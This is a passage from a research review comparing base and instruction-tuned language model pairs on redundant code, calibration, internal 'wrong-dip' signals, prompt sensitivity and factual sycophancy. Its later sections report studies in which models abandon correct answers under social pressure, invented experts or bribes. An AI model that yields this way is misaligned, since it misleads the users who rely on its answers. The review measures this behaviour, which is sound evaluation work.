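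| ClassEval Completion, DeepSeek | 52.5% → 42.2% | 34% → 98% | 18 → 41 |

The last column gives rough estimates, since each share comes from only 50 failures. Redundant code became much more common in five of the six rows. The exception is Qwen on SAFIM, the large test of filling gaps in code in several programming languages, where it hardly changed.

ClassEval Completion is a different kind of task, in which the model writes a whole function from a description. Both instruct models solved more of these problems than their base models did, but they also produced redundant code more often.

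The DeepSeek results for HumanEval Infilling contain a mistake. The pass rates show the instruct model doing much worse, but a separate count lists 81 problems that only the instruct model solved and 37 that only the base solved, which would make the instruct model better. If that count is right, redundant code still rose, from about 14 to 26 per 100 problems.

Both families got worse at filling gaps overall, but the pattern also has exceptions at other sizes. On the same test, the share solved rose from 43.4% to 61.9% in the smallest Qwen pair and from 68.0% to 70.6% in the largest DeepSeek pair.

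The prompt format may have helped the base models. Chang and colleagues marked the gap with the special tokens that the developers had used for this task in pretraining. They suggest that a model may lose the ability to use these tokens during tuning. If so, the tuned models write some of the extra code because the prompt is unfamiliar.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Researchers can read the confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens or ask the model to state a percentage. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and gets 70%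 right has a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

Concern about tuning's effect on calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF then did little further damage.

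Recent comparisons of base and instruct pairs agree that implied confidence becomes less well calibrated after instruction tuning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy and calibration error both rose in all six pairs. They ran the instruct models with and without the chat template, which shows how much of the increase in error comes from the format. Without the template, the error rose by 13 points on average, with increases ranging from 2 points in the largest Llama model to 32 in the smallest Gemma model. The template added about 3 more points.

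*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives similar results on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The error rose from 2.5 to 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.2 to 32.5 in Gemma-3-12B. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions. The error rose in all nine comparisons, though only from 8.0 to 8.5 for Llama on school science questions.

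The damage extends to free-text answers as well as multiple choice. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many free-text answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Base models from several families were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, but instruct models were not reliably well calibrated.

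Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to pretraining. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would make it better at predicting text. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it tends to remove such gaps between confidence and accuracy. Reinforcement learning has a different goal and can bring them back. Reasoning step by step before answering also broke calibration, even in base models.

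No family in these comparisons became better calibrated on multiple-choice questions after tuning, as measured by implied confidence. For open-ended questions, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that some measures improved.

The families differ on stated confidence. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, tuning improved it in Qwen on all three sets of questions, in Llama on two and in Mistral on one.

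| Questions | Base: stated confidence and accuracy | Instruct: stated confidence and accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 49% and 82% | 90% and 82% | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Common sense | 47% and 71% | 91% and 76% | 24.0 → 15.9 |
| MMLU | 48% and 64% | 92% and 68% | 16.6 → 23.7 |

The base model was underconfident on every test. Tuning raised its stated confidence by a little over 40 points on each, which corrected the underconfidence on easy questions but made the model overconfident on hard ones.

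Other studies disagree even about whether tuning makes stated confidence better or worse. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that tuning consistently improved stated confidence but harmed implied confidence in seven languages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence got worse in all six of their pairs. This may be because Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn. Three of the four are always wrong, so the right average confidence is 25%, and a model that becomes more confident about everything will nearly always score worse.

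### Do these failures have a common cause?

All of these tests penalise a model for producing a narrow range of outputs or sticking to one style of answering. Post-training rewards good answers, and a model can earn that reward by giving its best answer in its best style every time. This would explain why these failures grew worse in every family, since all the developers train for good answers even though their methods differ.

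The explanation works well for implied confidence and sampling. Proskurina and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over the possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the spread shrank in all nine comparisons. For Qwen on MMLU, it fell from 0.43 to 0.13 while accuracy stayed at 72%, so the model became much more confident but no more accurate. The explanation also fits the finding that tuning harmed sampling from a distribution, which has no single correct answer, but not describing the distribution, which has one.

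Stated confidence seems to be largely a fixed style, at least in two families. Llama's instruct model averaged between 90% and 92% confidence on each of the three question sets and Mistral's averaged between 91% and 94%, although their accuracy ranged from 60% to 83%. Qwen's average confidence varied more, from 39% to 69%.

A fixed style could also explain the redundant code and the short restricted answers, but the evidence is weaker. An explanation that covers both writing too much and writing too little could fit almost any failure, unless researchers specify in advance which style a model has learned and where it should do harm.

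Three of the studies used the same three pairs, so comparing their results gives a rough check on whether one change in the models caused all the failures. If it did, the pairs that changed most on one test should also change most on the others.

| Pair | Rise in sampling distance | Average rise in implied calibration error | Extra loss under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 10.8 points | 55 points |
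| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 11.0 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 3.2 points | 18 points |

The families rank in roughly the same order on sampling and calibration, with Llama changing least on both. The order is different for restrictions, where Mistral changes least. Three pairs are only weak evidence, but they suggest that a narrower range of outputs causes the first two failures and that something else causes the third. The studies also overlap in the families they test, so they cover fewer families than the number of studies suggests.

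On questions with one right answer, narrowing a model's range of outputs makes the base model's most common answer even more common. This should reduce errors where the base model is usually right and increase them where it is usually wrong. Both Gemma base models were usually wrong on Sandoval's decimal test, so narrowing alone would have made them worse. They improved, so if that result is sound, post-training must have changed which answer the models gave most often.

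## Failures that tuning changed in opposite directions

In Sandoval's decimal test, tuning seemed to repair an error in Gemma and worsen it in Llama, but the increase in Llama was too small to trust. Other researchers have reported that tuning affected model families differently, but in most of these cases one family changed a lot and another hardly changed, which is weaker evidence than two clear changes in opposite directions.

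### What counts as a reversal

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug seems to help some patients and harm others. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* calls it a "qualitative interaction" when one treatment is better for one group and worse for the rest. If the drug helps everyone but helps some people more, the interaction is only quantitative. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which works against two types of early breast cancer but better against one.

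*Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* sets out the two hypotheses formally for men and women. For two model families with pair differences d₁ and d₂, they become:

- No reversal: d₁ and d₂ have the same sign.
- Reversal: one is positive and the other is negative.

To show a reversal, a researcher needs the error rate to fall in one family and rise in another, each by more than the margin of error. Suppose tuning changes the error rate by −30 points in family A and +5 in family B, each with a margin of error of 8 points. The families clearly differ, but B's true change could be anywhere from −3 to +13, so tuning may have had no effect on B or even helped slightly.

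Inferring a difference from one significant result and one non-significant result is also a mistake, as *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns. With a margin of error of 9 points, a change of −10 is significant and a change of −8 is not, although they differ by only 2 points. The researcher has to test the difference between the families directly.

A reversal, where errors fall in one family and rise in another, has one advantage over a difference in size because it doesn't depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as ratios. A difference in size can. For example, if errors fall from 40% to 20% in one family and from 4% to 2% in another, the changes are very different in percentage points but identical as ratios.

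With more than two groups, researchers can use the Gail–Simon test. They square each group's t value (the change divided by its standard error) and add up the squares separately for the groups that rose and the groups that fell. The test gives evidence of a reversal only if the smaller sum is larger than chance would produce. Tests of this kind have little power, so a small study can easily miss a real reversal.

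### Wrong in the middle layers, right at the end

The best candidate for a failure that tuning changed in opposite directions is an error inside the network that normally doesn't reach the output. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found that a model's middle layers can briefly favour the wrong answer before later layers correct it.

Deng wrote 278 pairs of short texts. The texts in each pair differ in only one element, which reverses the meaning, and both have the same two candidate answers. An invented example is "The guard lets visitors in" and "The guard does not let visitors in", each followed by a question with the answers "yes" and "no". Of the pairs, 200 flip a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 change a permission.

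At each layer, Deng applied the model's final output step early, to see which answer the model favoured so far:

margin = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

difference = margin after the first text − margin after the second text

Suppose the final margins are 4 after the text that means "yes" and −3 after the text that means "no". The difference is 7, so the model has told the texts apart correctly. Subtracting one margin from the other cancels any general preference for the word "yes". If the margins at a middle layer are 1.0 and 1.5, the difference is −0.5, so at that point the model leans more towards "yes" after the text that means "no". Deng calls the deepest such point between 25% and 90% of the way through the network the "wrong-dip".

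Reading a middle layer this way can mislead because the output step is meant for the last layer. Deng therefore transplanted the internal state from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model then favoured. If it favoured the wrong one, the transplanted state carried that preference. For Llama, the direct reading gave a dip of 0.72, and the transplant gave only 0.023. Deng used the transplant measure for all comparisons between families.

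The table shows how much larger the dip was in the instruct model than in the base model. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Deng's t values.

| Pair | Change in dip | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | −0.019 to +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | −0.006 to +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | +0.112 to +0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | +0.101 to +0.175 |
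| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | +0.107 to +0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | +0.144 to +0.220 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | +0.021 to +0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −0.052 to −0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −0.078 to +0.016 |

The rise in the four larger Qwen2.5 models is clear. The confidence interval for Llama's fall barely excludes zero, with a p-value of about 0.02. Because Deng tested nine pairs, a Bonferroni correction would divide the usual 5% threshold by nine and require a p-value below 0.0056, which Mistral's rise meets but Llama's fall does not.

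The Gail–Simon test result is similar. The two pairs that fell have t values of −2.31 and −1.29, whose squares sum to 7.0. With nine pairs, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 16% of the time. If Deng had planned from the start to compare only Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the figure would be about 3%. Both figures are rough because the test assumes independent groups, but all the models answered the same questions.

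The evidence that the families differ is much stronger. The change in Qwen2.5-7B exceeds the change in Llama-3-8B by 0.166, about seven standard errors. It also differs from the change in Qwen3-8B by more than five standard errors, although both Qwen models come from Alibaba. A result for one generation of a developer's models may therefore not hold for the next.

None of this was visible in the answers, since every model got at least 97% of the pairs right. The dip is a possible precursor of failure and matters mainly if someone later damages the layers that correct it. When Deng compressed the late layers of small Qwen models, questions with large dips were three to seven times as likely to change from right to wrong. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching off the contribution of the last 15% of layers lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%. Answers changed on 11% of the questions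 in the third with the largest dips and on none in the third with the smallest.

The dip did not predict which answers would change when Deng stored the weights at lower precision, another common way to shrink a model. It was also almost unrelated to whether small changes to the prompt altered the answer. Tuning may have made larger Qwen2.5 models more dependent on their late layers, but that does not mean it made them worse at handling negation.

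### Step-by-step reasoning in small code models

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, studied a failure that anyone can see in the output. They gave code models programming problems with and without the comment "Think step by step before implementing", and ran the resulting programs to see whether they worked. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems:

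| Model | Solved without the comment | Solved with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruct | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruct | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 points |

Both Qwen changes are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The pattern held on a second set of 500 problems, where the base model gained 4.0 points and the instruct model lost 3.6. On a third set, the base model gained 3.4 points and the instruct model lost 2.6, but that loss could be due to chance.

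The comment's effect did reverse within this one pair, but tuning raised the Qwen model's score both without the comment (by 54.8 points) and with it (by 26.2 points).

The effect is large in Qwen and not detectable in DeepSeek. The p-value implies that the comment lowered the DeepSeek instruct model's score by no more than about 5 points, so the two families did respond differently, though not in opposite directions.

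Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that about a third of the loss in the Qwen instruct model came from a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The comment lengthened the model's average answer from 227 to 339 tokens and raised the share cut off before the code was complete from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of the answers cut off this way failed. Among the answers that fit within the limit, the share that worked also fell, from 67% to 52%.

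Ghoshal and colleagues tried eleven comments and reported the results on half of the HumanEval problems. The Qwen instruct model solved 47.6% of these with no comment, 34.1% when told to think step by step, and 48.8% when told to plan its solution before coding, so the results do not show that reasoning itself became harmful. The base model solved 4.9% with no comment, 15.9% with the step-by-step comment, and 22.0% when told to use type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a function takes.

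The comments may help a base model produce a finished program. Without a comment, nearly half of the 1.5B base model's answers reached the token limit with no complete block of code. The 14B base model solved 15.9% of the full set without the comment and 44.5% with it, while its instruct partner solved 84.1% without it. Since one added line helped the 14B base model so much, it probably had trouble with the format of the task as well as with programming.

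The harm to the instruct models also disappeared at larger sizes, with changes of −0.6 points at 7B and +2.4 at 14B, neither significant. CodeLlama-7B's base model lost 6.7 points, but Ghoshal and colleagues did not test its instruct version.

### Option labels and prompt formats

A model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question should get it right whether the options are labelled with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right label, so a model that replied "2" when the label was "B" got no credit.

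Five base and instruct pairs were each tested with no worked examples in the prompt and then with three. Average accuracy across label formats rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but the gap between the best and worst formats narrowed in only five.

| Pair | Change in spread, no examples | Change in spread, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | +0.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen 1.5B | +4.5 points | +6.9 points |
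| Qwen 14B | −25.6 points | −26.3 points |
| Llama 8B | +6.1 points | −10.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | −6.8 points | −1.1 points |

Lim and Lim did not test these changes for significance. With about 12,000 questions, changes of a point or less could be noise, but most of the others are too large to be. Without examples, the rise in Llama and the falls in Mistral and the largest Qwen model appear to be real changes in opposite directions. With three examples, however, Llama also improves. The largest contrast in the table is between two sizes of Qwen.

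The spread can widen even when a model improves with every kind of label. Without examples, Llama's accuracy rose by 8.1 points for numbers, 4.6 for letters and 2.0 for Roman numerals, and the spread grew because the gains were uneven. With three examples, its spread narrowed partly because accuracy with numbers fell by 9.2 points. Judged by spread alone, the first result would count as amplification and the second as repair.

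An earlier study had already found mixed effects of this kind. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index of how much a model's responses depend on the form of a prompt. They wrote several versions of each prompt with the same meaning and recorded the response to each. For every response, they then compared its probability under its own prompt with its probability under another version:

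sensitivity = average of |log(probability under other prompt / probability under own prompt)| / number of tokens

A score of 0 means the form of the prompt makes no difference, while a score of 1.1 means switching prompts typically changes the probability of each token by a factor of about three. On both MMLU and BBH, Chatterjee and colleagues changed only the template, for example by replacing "Q:" with "Question:".

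| Pair | MMLU, base → instruct | BBH, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.97 → 0.54 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 1.03 → 1.30 |

On MMLU, tuning made Mistral more sensitive to templates and the other three pairs less sensitive. On BBH, all four directions were reversed, and Mistral was the only pair that improved. The effect of tuning on template sensitivity therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model family.

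When Chatterjee and colleagues reworded open-ended requests instead of changing a template, all four instruct models were more sensitive to the change than their base models. The sensitivity score rose from 0.25 to 0.66 in Llama-2 and from 0.24 to 0.30 in Mistral.

### Knowledge of population statistics

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know how common things are among different groups of Americans, such as diabetes among people of a given age, sex and income. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with figures from large national surveys. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities matched the survey, and 0 means the model did no better than a guess without knowledge of the group.

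Averaged over 94 tasks, each of five instruct models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families scored at least as well as its base model. Tuning lowered scores on some tasks, mostly in DeepSeek and Gemma 3.

This is not a reversal between families, because no family got worse overall. Scores on a few of the 94 tasks would probably fall by chance, and Plečko and colleagues did not test the tasks individually. Their scoring may also hide some harm, because it raises every negative score to 0. If a base model already scores 0 on a task, tuning can raise that score but not lower it.

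*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruct models held the beliefs they shared with their base models more firmly in 28 of 36 comparisons. The other eight are reversals only if their changes are distinguishable from zero. The comparisons are also not independent, because the same model pairs appear in several subject areas.

### Recipe, size or starting level?

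Size alone cannot explain the main differences between families, because each study compared models of similar size. Deng compared Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Ghoshal and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Within a family, though, whether an effect appeared at all often depended on model size. In Qwen2.5, the rise in the dip began between 1.5B and 3B, and the harm from the step-by-step comment disappeared between 1.5B and 7B. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) has a user toss a fair coin to choose between a harmful and a harmless task, and measures whether the model expects the harmless side to come up more often. Base models showed almost no such bias. In instruct models the bias generally grew with size, and in Gemma 3 it went from slightly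 negative at 4B to strongly positive in the larger models. Comparing the small Gemma with a large Qwen could therefore make an effect of size look like an effect of family.

Tuning can also seem to affect families differently just because their base models started at different levels. Among the five families in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the Qwen2.5-7B base model already gave in to misleading hints about as often as instruct models did. The difference between it and its instruct model would be small even if that instruct model behaved just like the others. This is much less of a problem for the code study's HumanEval results, because the Qwen and DeepSeek base models started within a point of each other and their instruct models within about three points. It is a problem in Deng's study, where the Llama base model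 had a dip of only 0.049 on a separate set of questions, so tuning had little to remove.

The base model and the recipe, meaning the data and methods of post-training, are the hardest explanations to separate. Deng attributes the differences in the dip to the recipe. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that Qwen's tuning data contained more explanation around the code, while DeepSeek's was mostly code. They also list pretraining data and network design as possible causes. The comment lengthened the DeepSeek instruct model's answers by only 2 tokens on average, which fits their suggestion about the tuning data. But Chang and colleagues found that tuning made a larger DeepSeek-Coder model add a great deal of redundant code, so its output is not always compact.

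Models tuned with different recipes can also change in the same direction. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Llama, Qwen and Mistral all became worse at random choice after tuning, although Llama's recipe is based on RLHF, Qwen's includes DPO, and Mistral's uses neither.

Comparing released pairs alone cannot show whether a difference comes from the base model or the tuning recipe. Deng's fine-tuning experiments come closer to separating the two, because they trained three base models in much the same way, on the correct answers to questions like those in the test. Deng then measured the dip again with the transplant.

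| Base model | Dip before | Dip after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 |

Similar training increased the dip in both Qwen models but not in Llama, so the effect seems to depend on the base model and not only on the training recipe. The evidence is limited because Deng used different test questions for the 7B model and reported no significance test for Llama's small fall.

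The training recipe also matters. Alibaba's post-training barely changed the dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Deng's training nearly tripled it. When Deng added a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers, the dip in the same model fell to 0.043.

The evidence that the training recipe matters is stronger for sensitivity to templates. Chatterjee and colleagues trained the Llama-2 and Mistral base models on FLAN, a large collection of instructions. The sensitivity score on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23 in Llama-2 and from 1.22 to 0.67 in Mistral. Since suitable training could make Mistral's base model less sensitive, the rise in the released instruct model probably came from its developer's recipe. However, FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in varied templates, so it trained both models on almost exactly what the test measured.

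## Sycophancy across 56 models: how size changes the effect of tuning

In several of the families discussed, the effect of tuning changed with model size, but no study had enough pairs to show a general pattern. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 base and instruct pairs. Tuning usually made large models more resistant to pressure, but it made some small models much less resistant.

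Factual sycophancy means giving up a correct answer under social pressure. For example, a model might name Canberra as Australia's capital, then switch to Sydney because the user is "very sure" of it. Agreeing with a user's taste in films doesn't count, because there is no correct answer.

### Thirteen kinds of pressure

The 56 models come from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. Each question had two lettered options, the true answer and a plausible false one, called the bait. De Marez and colleagues used five baits per question and tried the options in both orders, so a preference for one letter would cancel out.

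The questions were filtered separately for each model, because a model can't give up an answer it never had. Without pressure, the model had to give the true answer a higher probability than the bait. It also had to produce the true answer at least once in 20 free-text attempts. The median question that passed far exceeded this minimum, with 19 correct answers out of 20.

They then added one of 13 statements to the prompt. Eight of them endorsed the bait:

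| Who endorses the bait, or why | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| The user, very sure | 47% |
| A random person | 46% |
| The user, fairly sure | 34% |
| A reward for choosing the bait | 33% |
| The user, unsure | 24% |
| A majority of people | 21% |
| The user, very unsure | 17% |

The other five were controls that endorsed no answer. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. In the fifth, the user offered a reward without saying for which answer. All five flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so the endorsement caused the changes, rather than the user's claimed status or the offer of a reward.

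### Small pairs and large pairs

De Marez and colleagues compared the two models in each pair by each model's highest flip rate under any one kind of pressure. By this worst-case measure, the instruct model was more robust than its base in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

They split the pairs at the median size, 7 billion parameters. Among the larger pairs, the instruct models did significantly better on three different paired tests (p = 0.006 to 0.012). Among the smaller pairs, the same tests found no significant difference (p = 0.20 to 0.77). The difference between the two halves was also significant when tested directly (p = 0.0008).

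Tuning lowered the worst-case flip rate in some small models, by a median of 9 points, and raised it in others, by a median of 42 points.

Seven billion parameters is the midpoint of the sizes tested, not a threshold at which the effect changes. Tuning switches from harmful to helpful as size increases, and stays helpful, in only two families, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. In the other four, the effect switches back and forth. The pattern is therefore much clearer across all 23 pairs than within any one family, and it can't be used to predict what tuning will do to a particular small model.

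In the count of 17, the two models in a pair may also have answered different questions, because each model had its own filtered set. The next analysis avoids this problem by using only questions that both models passed.

### Margin and push

A flip rate combines two things: how strongly a model favours the true answer to begin with, and how far the pressure moves it. De Marez and colleagues measured them separately. The truth margin is the model's preference for the true answer when nobody is pressing it:

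truth margin = log P(true answer) − log P(bait)

The push is the amount by which pressure lowers this number, so:

final margin = truth margin − push

The answer flips when the push is larger than the truth margin. For a base and an instruct model facing the same question and pressure, subtracting one final margin from the other gives:

change in final margin = (instruct truth margin − base truth margin) + (base push − instruct push)

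The first bracket is the change in margin. The second is the change in sensitivity, which is positive if pressure moves the instruct model less. Here is an invented example with two possible results of tuning:

| Model | Truth margin | Push | Final margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | −1 | Flips |
| Instruct, version A | 8 | 10 | −2 | Flips |
| Instruct, version B | 8 | 7 | +1 | Holds |

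Before any pressure, the base model gives the true answer a probability of 88%, and both instruct versions give it more than 99.9%. Tuning raised the margin by 6 in both versions. In version A it also raised the push by 7, so the answer still flips, but in version B it raised the push by only 4, and the answer holds. A flip rate alone would not show that the margin grew equally in both.

In the real data (28,704 comparisons on 87 questions), tuning raised the truth margin by a median of 10.75 logits, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 47,000. The push also grew, with a median change in sensitivity of −2.67 logits. Flips fell from 23.3% to 16.3%, but this drop is reliable only across questions, not across model pairs.

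Part of the 10.75-logit increase comes from a change of scale, so the figure overstates the protection that tuning gives. The instruct models' truth margins were spread 3.9 times as widely as the base models'. If tuning only multiplied every margin and every push by 3.9, the base model in the example would go from a margin of 2 and a push of 3 to a margin of 7.8 and a push of 11.7, and its answer would still flip.

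De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's numbers by the spread of its own margins. The gain in truth margin remained large, at 1.10 standard deviations. The change in sensitivity shrank to +0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to +0.49 when they resampled the model pairs, so it may be zero. On average, tuning protected answers by strengthening the preference for the truth, and on this scale the instruct models were about as easy to push as their base models. The rescaled gain is a better guide to protection than the raw figure of 10.75, because stretching the scale doesn't prevent any flips. De Marez and colleagues still prefer the raw figure because flips happen in raw logits.

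Earlier comparisons found that tuning makes models overconfident, and De Marez and colleagues warn that correcting the overconfidence could weaken resistance to pressure. According to the formula, shrinking all the logits by the same factor, as raising the temperature does, would not change which answers flip. But a method that reduces truth margins more than pushes would cause more flips.

### Why a larger margin doesn't always help

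The benefit of tuning depended on the kind of pressure. Tuning reduced flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, by 6.3 points under the three kinds of outside endorsement, and by only 0.7 points under bribery. The gain in truth margin was the same in all three cases because De Marez and colleagues measured it before applying any pressure.

Under bribery, tuning raised the typical final margin by 7.19 logits but hardly changed the flip rate. It prevented 327 flips that had occurred in the base models and introduced 301 new ones. Most of the gain in margin went to answers that were already safe from flipping, while the flip rate depends only on answers close to flipping.

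Margins and pushes also changed with size. The figures below compare the smallest and largest models in each family. They are medians, so the first two rows don't add up exactly to the third.

| Change from smallest to largest, in logits | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Sensitivity (positive means less push) | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Final margin | +2.19 | +9.55 |

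Larger instruct models had much larger margins than smaller ones and were slightly harder to push. Larger base models had somewhat larger margins but were slightly easier to push, and their flip rates showed no clear trend with size. At 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning increased margins only modestly and made models easier to push, by a median of 0.91 standard deviations. This is how an instruct model can end up less robust than its base.

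In a simulation, De Marez and colleagues gave base and instruct models the same average margin and the same average sensitivity. This removed about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning (95% interval: 55% to 92%). The result partly follows from the definitions, since margin and push together determine every flip. The simulation describes how small models lose robustness, but it doesn't explain why tuning increases the push in small models and not in large ones.

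### Llama models and false experts

Other studies have found that tuning increases sycophancy in models well above 4 billion parameters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama pairs on 285 four-option MMLU questions. In each prompt, one or two invented experts with impressive credentials endorsed a wrong answer. The study used all three wrong answers to each question, which gave 855 prompts for each layout.

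| Experts in the prompt | Llama-3.0-8B, base → instruct | Llama-3.1-8B, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One, in four layouts | 34–46% → 67–80% | 47–63% → 77–89% |
| Two, standard opening | 61% → 96% | 81% → 90% |
| Two, varied opening | 62% → 91% | 72% → 91% |

The instruct model followed the experts more often in all 12 comparisons. This doesn't directly contradict the 56-model study, whose only Llama models are from version 3.2. The text-only models in that version have 1 and 3 billion parameters, so the two studies share no Llama pair. Tuning may affect Llama differently from the other families at this size.

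### Four base models that almost never gave in

The five-family study *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* overlaps with the 56-model study. It covers seven kinds of misleading hint, of which the closest to sycophancy is a user's remark that a certain wrong option is the answer. The rates below are calculated from the five-family study's published counts and cover only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

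| Pair | Base: gave in | Instruct: gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 412 (0.5%) | 896 of 2,648 (34%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 of 660 (2%) | 425 of 2,998 (14%) |
| Mistral-7B | 19 of 225 (8%) | 811 of 2,217 (37%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46 of 638 (7%) | 918 of 2,117 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 457 of 1,801 (25%) | 378 of 2,858 (13%) |

In Qwen, the only family whose base model often gave in to hints, tuning cut the rate from 54% to 24% across all seven kinds of hint. In the other four families, the base models rarely gave in, and tuning seems to have caused nearly all of the failure.

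The results for those four may be unreliable, because the base models received exactly the same prompts as the instruct models but had only a tenth to a third as many usable questions. On one small set of questions, all four base models had exactly 81 usable questions and gave in on none of them. That would be a strange coincidence if they were answering the questions, but it would happen if all four gave the same letter every time. A model that always answers "A" is right whenever the answer is A, and no hint can change its answer. The base models may therefore have given in rarely because they could not do the task in this format.

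Qwen2.5-7B is the only base model that clearly could do it. The study suggests this may be because Alibaba used earlier Qwen instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The result for this pair agrees with the 56-model study, in which Qwen3-14B was the only pair above 4 billion parameters that tuning made less robust.

### Holding a position over several turns

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, had a simulated user press a model for up to five turns. Only one of the study's three tests found no clear effect of post-training, although De Marez and colleagues cite this as the study's finding. In the table, higher numbers mean more resistance. The 70B row compares a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3.3 instruct model, so it is not a strict pair.

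| Models, base → instruct | Debate: kept its side after one objection | Stereotypes: turns before giving in | False premises: turns before giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 15% | 1.33 → 0.72 | 1.65 → 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 98% | 1.41 → 1.14 | 2.12 → 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% → 100% | 1.77 → 1.32 | 2.15 → 2.35 |
| Llama 8B | 94% → 45% | 1.53 → 0.85 | 1.59 → 1.45 |
| Llama 70B | 100% → 99% | 1.99 → 1.39 | 2.40 → 1.90 |
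| Gemma-2-9B | 92% → 86% | 1.17 → 2.36 | 1.51 → 1.86 |

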